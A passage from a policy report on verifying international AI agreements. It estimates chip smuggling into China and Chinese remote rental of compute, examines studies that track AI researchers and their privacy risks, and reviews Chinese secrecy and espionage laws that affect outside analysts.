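| November 19, 2026 | The United States requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It also restricts remote rental to Chinese companies. |

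ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in the year when it was legal to do so. An analyst who found H800s in China would therefore need to know when they arrived to judge whether they were smuggled.

Lawful sales are also hard to count as they happen. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), the US Commerce Department has approved the sale to China of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. These chips may not all have been delivered. If analysts assumed that all 880,000 had arrived when only half had, they would overcount by 440,000 chips, as many as some estimates of all the chips ever smuggled.

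### What the records can establish

**Company filings** are the best evidence of lawful sales. ChinaTalk puts China's lawful purchases from foreign companies at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, whereas it made the later chips specifically for China.

Company filings can be misleading about where chips end up. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Because Southeast Asia had few AI companies, they infer that a reasonable share of the chips went to China. But Singapore's prime minister said in November 2026 that the chips Megaspeed bought had never entered the country. Chips from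 a sale booked in Singapore may have gone to a lawful buyer in Malaysia just as easily as to a smuggler.

**Shipping, customs and corporate records** can show who sent goods to whom and what the parties declared. They usually don't track goods past the declared destination. A company register lists an importer's owners, but Grunewald and Fist say it can take years to uncover what a shell company did. A freight company that appears in the records may not have known about the smuggling, which is a reason to be careful about naming it.

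**Tender notices** invite suppliers to bid for a contract. ChinaTalk used tender documents, along with other reports, to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in foreign data centers. A tender is evidence of what a buyer wanted, sometimes including the chip model, but the buyer may have canceled the contract or received something else.

**Resale listings** show that a market exists. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for export-controlled servers and 75 for individual chips. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be

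57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist put this total at around 100,000 but call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and two sellers may be advertising the same stock. But large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers, so their orders would not appear in listings.

**Court documents** are the most detailed source on individual deals, because investigators can obtain bank records and private emails. But an indictment is only an allegation, and it can appear long after the events. Epoch AI notes that the US government put a hold on shipments to one suspected front company long before the charges became public.

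**Interviews** give the best view of the market inside China, where outsiders lack access to private business data. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Sellers may exaggerate to attract customers, so *The Information* checked its interviews with eight smugglers against procurement documents and accounts from Nvidia employees and authorized distributors. It traced an order for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a Malaysian data center to a buyer in China. Nvidia had required an on-site inspection because the order was so large, but the chips left Malaysia weeks after they arrived. An inspection shows only where chips are on the day of the visit, and the same is true of Nvidia's count at Megaspeed.

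Grunewald and Fist compare tracing chips smuggled into China with the search for Western chips in Russian weapons. Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons, so researchers could examine the chips directly, but no one in China has a similar reason to hand over a smuggled server.

### Megaspeed

The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a republished *New York Times* investigation from December 2026, covers Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not do business with. But according to shipping records, Megaspeed received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips over roughly the next eight months.

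The reporters also used court filings, company and government documents, and interviews with more than a dozen people who spoke anonymously. An internal schedule listed meetings between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's chair in July 2025, but the article says it is unknown whether they took place. The shipping records are good evidence that the sales block failed, but they don't show that the equipment went on to China.

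Nvidia replied that it took smuggling allegations seriously and was cooperating with the US investigation. It also announced it would hire a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where servers are. The Korea Times describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering some AI data centers. Megaspeed said it was conducting an internal investigation and declined to comment further.

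US and Singaporean officials questioned Megaspeed's chair in June 2025. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning. It is still investigating possible false declarations, and the US Commerce and Justice departments are conducting a criminal investigation. In late November 2026, the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Both governments had powers to search offices and seize documents, but neither had publicly established where the missing chips went.

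### Three prosecutions

The largest US case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, prosecutors charged a company co-founder with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

Epoch AI reports that the indictment describes $2.5 billion of sales to a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, but it gives a value, $510 million, for only some of those that arrived there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. If only $510 million worth reached China, with the same mix of chips, the total would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

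Prosecutors also allege that the front company couldn't store or use so many servers. Outsiders could help check such claims. Even at the H100's rating of 700 watts, 80,000 chips and their accompanying equipment would need about 97 megawatts of IT power, so a supposed buyer with no data center of that size would look suspicious. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a Thai buyer lacked the power capacity for its orders. The same report says US officials believe smugglers have moved at least 115,000 chips.

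In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, according to the indictment, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

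An outsider with only the packing list would have counted those servers as Malaysian, and only a private email showed that this was wrong. The order accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the value cited in the charges. The newspaper could not reach the owner for comment. Nvidia said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes a scheme involving 130 servers with B300 chips. The *New York Times*, which viewed the indictment, reports that the group allegedly smuggled 74 servers to China. Both figures may be right, since a server can be part of a scheme without reaching China. Such servers typically hold eight chips, so 74 would contain about 600. That is a tiny share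 of any national estimate, but the case undermines Huang's 2025 claims to reporters that there was no evidence of diversion and that the machines were too large to smuggle.

### How many chips smugglers moved

CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would enter China in 2023. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was about 140,000. Smuggling probably grew, but journalists had also uncovered much larger orders in the meantime, so part of the increase in the estimates may come from better evidence.

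| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000–770,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

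All three use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and records the range of results. The main part of Grunewald and Fist's model is a multiplication:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor

One smuggling estimate is based on 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The low ends multiply to about 7,800 chips a year and the high ends to 1.8 million. Middle values of 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each give 117,000 a year, close to the estimate's median. An exact count of vendors would remove only a fourfold uncertainty. The assumed sales per vendor vary almost sixtyfold, and few reporters ever see the accounts that would narrow that range.

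The model also includes a 20 percent chance that cloud companies divert larger quantities alongside the small vendors, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. Grunewald and Fist warn that the model may understate how hard smuggling is, because they concentrated on ways it could succeed.

Epoch AI combines two estimates of chip smuggling. One follows Grunewald and Fist's vendor model. The other starts with public allegations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the allegations.

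A rough version of the second calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the figure to roughly 150,000. It then divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public:

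- If 80 percent becomes public, the total is about 190,000.
- If 25 percent becomes public, the total is about 610,000.
- If 10 percent becomes public, the total is about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's estimate from this method is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which no one has measured directly for chips. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central detection rate of 25 percent.

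One new case can change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public. The three estimates are also only partly independent. ChinaTalk's total includes Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, Epoch AI borrows much of their vendor model, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If those investigations missed an entire channel, all three estimates would be too low.

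For a treaty, the width of Epoch AI's range matters more than the median. Its ends are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 each. An authority relying on these estimates could not tell whether such clusters existed, let alone where they were.

### China's total, and the chips it rents

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its total has four parts:

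| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figure for Chinese-made chips comes largely from company reports, but it is less certain that the chips perform as advertised.

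A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated that China needs at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and serve users. If China uses only 20 percent of its total capacity at any time, that total is also 2.8 million. The match is encouraging because the two analysts worked separately, but it depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. Assuming 40 percent would give 1.4 million, and assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

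Remote rental is the largest of the four parts and the hardest to observe. A Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data center over the internet, so no chip crosses a border, and satellite images don't identify a site's customers. In Johor, Malaysia, large Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times, but that figure doesn't separate AI chips from other hardware.

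King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from known rentals. For the upper figure, she starts with worldwide sales of about 20 million and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity US AI developers use. The remainder is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound if press reports are accurate. Cloud companies could narrow the range immediately, but they don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies, and the four largest American providers wouldn't tell ChinaTalk when it asked.

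Until November 2026, these rentals were mostly outside US export rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license if they know chips are going to a data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

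The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that existing providers have 90 days to get a license and that the requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. A provider's license would therefore not reveal all the chips its Chinese customers rent.

The rule may still create the records that researchers have lacked. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Commerce Department expects exporters to keep records of foreign data centers' checks on their customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own those customers. Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Exporters will keep the American records in private compliance files, so outsiders will see them only if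 the government publishes totals or a case reaches court.

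## Tracking AI researchers and where they work

An advanced AI project needs specialists as well as chips, and most specialists have a public record before they join such a project. They put their names and employers on research papers, and many list their degrees and jobs on LinkedIn or a personal website. Analysts combine these records to trace their careers from university to their current employer.

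### How talent studies are made

A talent study starts with a list of authors from a conference or from one company's papers. Most well-known studies use the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Analysts match each name to a profile, record the person's degrees and jobs, and count people by country.

The results depend on the counting rules. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* sets out those used by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo defined a researcher's country of origin as the country of their first degree, so an American who took a first degree in Beijing would count as Chinese. If a paper listed several employers for one author, MacroPolo chose the one that matched the author's email address.

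MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang extended the series to the 2025 conference in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). *The Economist* also applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference, in an article that La Nación published in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

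Other studies follow a particular group of researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample six years later. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the researchers who wrote the Chinese company DeepSeek's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston added two more DeepSeek papers in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution.

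| Study | People traced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 conference | 675 authors | 29% took their first degree in China |
| MacroPolo, 2022 conference | 867 authors | 47% took their first degree in China |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 conference | 10,280 authors | 57% took their first degree in China; 41% work in China and 34% in the US |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin authors at US institutions in 2019 | 87 still in the US, 10 in China, 3 elsewhere |
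| Zegart and Johnston | 201 DeepSeek authors | 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations |
| Hoover Institution update | 271 DeepSeek authors | 145 had only ever had Chinese affiliations |

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 2022 sample of 186 papers, which is about right for a random sample of that size (0.98 ÷ √186 ≈ 0.07). The rise from 29 to 47 percent is too large to be due to chance.

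Carnegie's sample is large enough that chance matters little, but it covers only 40 percent of the conference's 25,677 authors. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that Ma and Yang depended on authors keeping structured online profiles, and that their sample over-represents academics. China leads the United States by seven points among the authors they traced, but the two countries would be level if the United States led by about five points among the other 60 percent. Ma and Yang believe the academic bias does not change the direction of their results for either country.

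Conference author lists are also an imprecise guide to who builds a company's models. According to *The Economist*, about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at US institutions have a first degree from China. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, only 15 percent had any degree from China, although that list also includes marketing and design staff.

### Name-matching errors

Zegart and Johnston took their career histories from OpenAlex, a free catalog of research that gives each author an ID. Software can split one person's papers between two IDs or merge two people under one. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 scholars in China and 900 in the United States. Of the scholars in China, 87 had several OpenAlex IDs and 72 had none. Of those in the United States, 54 had several and 108 had none, so about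 18 percent of each group had one problem or the other. The true rate may be higher, because Zhao and Chen discarded any name linked to more than three email addresses, which removed many of the hardest cases.

Merging different people into one record is a particular risk with Chinese names, because different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name "Zhiguo Zhang", which probably belong to three people.

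The DeepSeek study probably contains errors of this kind. Its list of US institutions where DeepSeek's authors have worked or studied includes Pfizer, a cancer center and a nonprofit for infants and toddlers. It lists Boston Children's Hospital as one author's current employer. It also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to his public biography, he studied at Zhejiang University and built his companies in China.

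If many records combine researchers who share a name, the count of 111 authors with purely Chinese careers is probably too low, because a namesake's job abroad would remove an author from it. The study's main conclusion, that China can train such researchers by itself, would then be stronger than it appears. Zegart and Johnston also report that the 49 authors with US experience averaged about 2,200 citations, twice the average for all authors. Merging alone could produce some of that difference, because a merged record gains the namesake's citations along with the namesake's American employer.

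### Survivorship and delay

Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train Chinese researchers who then leave. Their sample made this result almost inevitable because they started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. A researcher who had stayed at Stanford or Google had almost no chance of appearing in it. This is survivorship bias, in which a study includes only the people who passed through some filter.

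Sheehan and Zhuang avoided that filter by starting with 100 people who were already in the United States, 87 of whom stayed. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 79 to 93 percent. Their result doesn't cover people who never moved to the United States. Carnegie found that 69 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were working in China after the 2025 conference, up from 57 percent in 2022. Both findings can be true if most of those who moved to the United States stayed while fewer others followed them.

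Papers also reveal job changes late. Authors submit to NeurIPS in May, and the conference announces its decisions in September. A researcher who changed jobs in June 2025 could not appear there under her new employer until about 15 months later. LinkedIn shows the change sooner if she updates her profile, but someone who joins a secret project may leave the old job listed.

### When specialists stop publishing

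Talent data can't show how many chips a country has or whether it has exceeded a compute cap. But the data might still help identify where to look more closely if a group of specialists suddenly stopped publishing.

The best-known precedent is from 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. He found no response and almost no new American papers on fission, though journals had published many two years earlier. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet program.

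Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940. But Soviet intelligence had obtained British reports on a possible bomb in the autumn of 1941, months before his letter, so it is hard to say how much his argument contributed to Stalin's decision. The missing papers supported what spies had already learned, but they could not have shown Stalin where the Americans were working or how far they had got.

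The same inference is weaker for AI, because commercial secrecy is now common. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training data in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers for competitive reasons. Most fission researchers in 1942 had been academics with strong reasons to publish, so it was much stranger for their whole field to stop publishing than it is for an AI company to do so.

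Suppose analysts follow 500 research teams, and one of them joins a secret project and stops publishing. If 1 percent of the others also stop publishing that year for ordinary reasons, the analysts will have about six silent teams to examine, or about 51 if 10 percent do. Database errors add false alarms, since a researcher whose new papers are listed under a second ID will seem to have stopped publishing. A government that expected to be watched could also tell its researchers to keep publishing minor results.

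Silence from researchers is therefore most informative when it starts suddenly at several universities and nobody can link it to a change in company policy. Even then, it is grounds for asking the researchers' employers about it but not for accusing anyone.

### Monitoring employment under a treaty

Some writers propose that a treaty authority track AI researchers' jobs directly. Koopmanschap and Barten find this measure in two of the eight proposals they compare: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten group it with whistleblower protection and interviews, as a way to use human sources to find hidden computing.

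The argument for monitoring jobs is that a secret project would have to recruit experts. A site with 1,000 chips may look like any other building, but the people able to use it well may already be known to their colleagues, who would notice if they left without saying where they were going. As a precedent for giving inspectors names, the UN Security Council in 2002 gave weapons inspectors the right to a list of everyone who had worked on Iraq's weapons programs, and to interview them in private. Many Iraqi scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder, which made the right to private interviews less useful in practice.

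However, employment records show where people work but not what they work on, so a company could run a forbidden project with its existing staff without changing any of those records. Newcomers are another gap. The Hoover update covers 356 DeepSeek authors but gives known affiliations for only 271, so a register built from similar data would start with no history for almost a quarter of them.

The number of people is also a problem. If an authority followed every author at one NeurIPS conference and 1 percent had an unexplained career gap, it would have to question more than 250 people. Nearly all would have an innocent explanation, such as illness or a new job outside research. Iraq's programs had a limited staff that inspectors could list, whereas AI research is an ordinary civilian occupation with tens of thousands of members. Routinely monitoring all of them does not seem worth the effort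 and intrusion. Asking a declared laboratory to account for a whole team that has left would take less work and intrude on far fewer people.

### Harm to researchers

A list that helps inspectors find AI specialists can also help spies find them. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States, looked for targets on LinkedIn. He also advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs. With a table of researchers' specialties, employers and home universities, he could have skipped much of that work.

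Such records can also lead investigators to treat an ethnic group as suspects. The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* identified 148 defendants, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage, and found that about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets.

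One defendant was Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. At his 2021 trial, an FBI agent testified that the case began with an internet search that seemed to link Hu to a Chinese talent program. The FBI watched him for nearly two years and tried to recruit him as an informant. A judge acquitted him, but the university had already dismissed him. It later offered him his job back.

The initiative also affected people who were never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin academics in the United States in 2021 and 2022. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic makes it hard to isolate the initiative's effect on departures. In AI, most Chinese-origin researchers already in the United States stayed. But Sheehan and Zhuang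 cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

A database error can have similar consequences. Universities and funders now check researchers' affiliations against government lists of suspect organizations. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes 6,191 false links to 192 listed organizations, including one between a Japanese engineering company and a Chinese entity with a similar name. These were about a quarter of a percent of the links OpenAlex checked, but it warns that a single false link can hold up a grant or put a researcher under investigation.

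Researchers in China face pressure from their own government. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), China has adopted rules that let officials bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. *The Information* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A study that wrongly says a DeepSeek engineer spent ten years in America could therefore cause her serious trouble.

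The mosaic effect applies to individual researchers. A paper shows what a researcher works on, a LinkedIn page shows where she studied, and a conference program shows when she will be abroad. A recruiter or a police officer can combine these sources to work out whom to approach and when.

### Statistics, named files and the law

Most of these harms can occur only if a researcher is named. Carnegie's finding that 41 percent of its sample works in China identifies no one, but Zegart and Johnston printed the names of DeepSeek's 31 core researchers and described several of their careers. Those researchers had signed the papers, but they had not published the career histories that the study attached to their names.

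The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about an identifiable person as personal data even if it is already public. It can also apply to organizations outside the EU that monitor people inside it. An analyst compiling career files needs a legal basis, often a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. She must collect only what she needs and correct errors. She must also tell people that she holds their data, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Data revealing ethnic origin have extra protection, so sorting researchers by whether their surnames look Chinese is legally riskier than sorting them by university. The law relaxes some of these duties for research and statistics if the analyst adds safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and EU countries make further exceptions for journalism.

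China's Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, but they can object, and a use that seriously affects them requires their consent. The law also covers foreign organizations that analyze the behavior of people in China. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law exempts most public information.

Anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, but removing names does not always make a small group anonymous. Sheehan and Zhuang report that five of the ten researchers who returned to China became professors at leading universities and two founded companies. Anyone with the 2019 conference's author list could probably work out who some of them are. Combining small groups before publication would protect these researchers and barely change the finding that most people stayed.

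## Chinese secrecy law and what outsiders can still see

Someone in Europe who compiles files on AI researchers mainly risks breaking privacy law. An analyst in China who collects facts about researchers, chips or data centers could also break laws on espionage, state secrets, data and mapping. These laws can't stop a foreign satellite from photographing a data center, but they affect the records and people that analysts need to interpret the photograph.

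### What the laws forbid

| Law | What it forbids | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Stealing, buying or illegally providing secrets, intelligence, or other material related to "national security and interests" | What those interests include |
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Illegally obtaining, copying or leaking classified information | When combined data become secret |
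| Data Security Law, 2021 | Exporting "important data" without following security rules, or giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval | Which data are important |
| Surveying and Mapping Law, revised 2017 | Surveying by foreigners without approval and a Chinese partner | How much measuring counts as surveying |

The Counter-Espionage Law is the broadest of the four. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the 2023 revision gave information related to "national security and interests" the same protection as state secrets. The term "intelligence" is also vague. In 2001, China's Supreme People's Court defined it as unpublished information about national security and interests, or information that should not be public under the rules. A figure could therefore count as intelligence even if a local office had published it on its website by mistake.

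The State Secrets Law requires officials to classify information through a formal procedure. But the 2024 revision also requires agencies to protect data that become a state secret when combined, which is known as the mosaic effect. Outsiders can't know in advance which combinations officials will consider secret.

In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of a database of more than 30,000 Chinese oil wells to his employer, a US consulting company. He said officials had classified the database only after the sale. People who trade in a catalog of data centers, with their coordinates and capacities, could face a similar danger.

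The Data Security Law is now somewhat easier to comply with. Since March 2024, companies that export data have been able to assume the data are not "important" unless a regulator has said so. But it is unclear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement body. If it did, a Chinese company would need its government's approval before handing over chip records.

China's mapping rules cover measuring the position and size of structures on the ground. A foreigner who records the corners of a data center with a GPS receiver could be breaking them, but someone who buys a satellite image abroad would not be. CGTN's *China releases first nationwide geometric reference imagery* (2026) reports that in August a Chinese ministry released images of the country's whole land area at a resolution better than 0.5 meters. A 2011 rule barred the public from using images that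 sharp, so the ministry may be limiting access to licensed users.

People in China face most of the legal risk. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, authorities can detain someone for up to 15 days for a minor violation, and can deport foreigners and bar them from returning for ten years. Under the Criminal Law, a person who illegally gives secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally faces five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a death sentence. Telecommunications, internet and delivery companies must assist state security investigators, according to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know about China's Counter-Espionage Law* adds that many provinces and cities, including Shanghai and Chongqing, have their own counter-espionage rules.

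### Changes in 2025 and 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) explains that companies have the same duties as before, but regulators can punish them more easily. Regulators can now fine a company for weak security without first showing that it ignored an order or that harm resulted. The penalties are higher for large data leaks. A Chinese database company that is unsure of the rules therefore has more reason to cut off a foreign customer.

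The amendments also apply to people abroad. Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* says Chinese authorities can sanction foreign entities that endanger China's cybersecurity, including by freezing their assets. Buying a satellite image hardly fits that description. A researcher who disguised her location to get into a blocked government website would be taking a greater risk.

Since August 2026, companies that process important data have had to assess their security risks every year and report the results to regulators. According to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026), regulators share these reports with the state security authorities. Official commentary gives AI model training as an example of a change that could call for an extra assessment. Some reports might therefore help a treaty inspector find out what a company is doing with its chips, but the rules provide for sharing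 them only within the Chinese government.

Enforcement has also continued. In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage. The authorities have published few details, so other foreigners can't learn much from the case about what to avoid.

### What happened to firms and databases in 2023

In March 2023, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a US firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. In May, state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consulting company that connects clients with industry experts. State television also reported that one of these experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, had received a six-year sentence for giving secrets and intelligence to foreigners.

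Around the same time, foreign researchers lost access to several sources. CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many overseas users from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign clients information from company registers. Researchers outside China could also no longer open some military procurement sites.

| Event | Official explanation | Unconfirmed explanation in the press |
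|---|---|---|
| Mintz raid | Illegal business activity, followed by a fine of about $1.5 million for unapproved statistical surveys | The firm's work on forced labor in Xinjiang |
| Capvision raids | Passing sensitive information to clients with links to foreign governments and armed forces | A warning to the whole consulting industry |
| CNKI restrictions | Rules on exporting data | Alarm at foreign research based on Chinese sources |
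| Wind restrictions | No detailed public explanation | The same alarm |

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect only in July, so it can't have been the legal basis for either raid. It wasn't a reaction to them either, since Allen & Overy's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* traces the revision to a legislative plan approved in December 2021, and the first public draft appeared a year later.

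The evidence for a link to American think tanks comes mainly from the *Wall Street Journal*. It reported in May 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, that research based on Chinese public records had prompted officials to restrict access. Much of this research came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2022, CSET identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that their own procurement notices were helping Washington design its export controls, which it tightened that October.

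The theory is plausible, but the Chinese government has not confirmed it. A simpler explanation for the CNKI restrictions is that CNKI was following China's rules on security reviews for data exports, which took effect in September 2022 and gave companies six months to comply. CNKI cited those rules in its notice to libraries and imposed the restrictions on April 1, a month after the deadline. Both explanations could be true if the think-tank reports made officials enforce the rules more strictly.

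The Ministry of State Security has since addressed the public directly. In August 2023, it opened an account on the messaging service WeChat and called on all of society to help catch spies. That December, it warned that foreign mapping software could collect sensitive data. In October 2024, it accused a foreign company of using a self-driving car project as cover for illegal mapping. These warnings have probably made Chinese companies more careful about location data, but nobody has measured the effect.

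### China's reasons and other countries' limits

China revised the Counter-Espionage Law to maintain "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to a spokesman for the legislature's legal commission quoted in China Daily. He also hoped the revision would raise public awareness. A year after the revised law took effect, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), published in the state newspaper Global Times, defended it as urgently necessary and cited a case involving Britain's foreign intelligence service. China does face foreign spying, but the article doesn't show that the authorities needed the law's wider definition of espionage to catch anyone.

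Other governments restrict similar information. US law bans unauthorized photography of designated military sites and lets regulators withhold detailed maps of the power grid. Since April 2025, it has also limited transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China. Germany makes satellite operators check whether their sharpest images are sensitive before selling them, and India reserves the most precise mapping for Indian companies. Like Chinese law, the United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 uses vague wording. It refers to the country's "safety or interests" without defining them.

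The bigger difference is how courts treat public information. In 1945, a US appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because he had used lawful public sources. A researcher in the United States can rely on that kind of precedent and challenge prosecutors in an open trial. In China, trials involving state secrets are closed, so a researcher there may not be able to find out how courts distinguished public information from state secrets in earlier cases.

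### What Horinger still reveals

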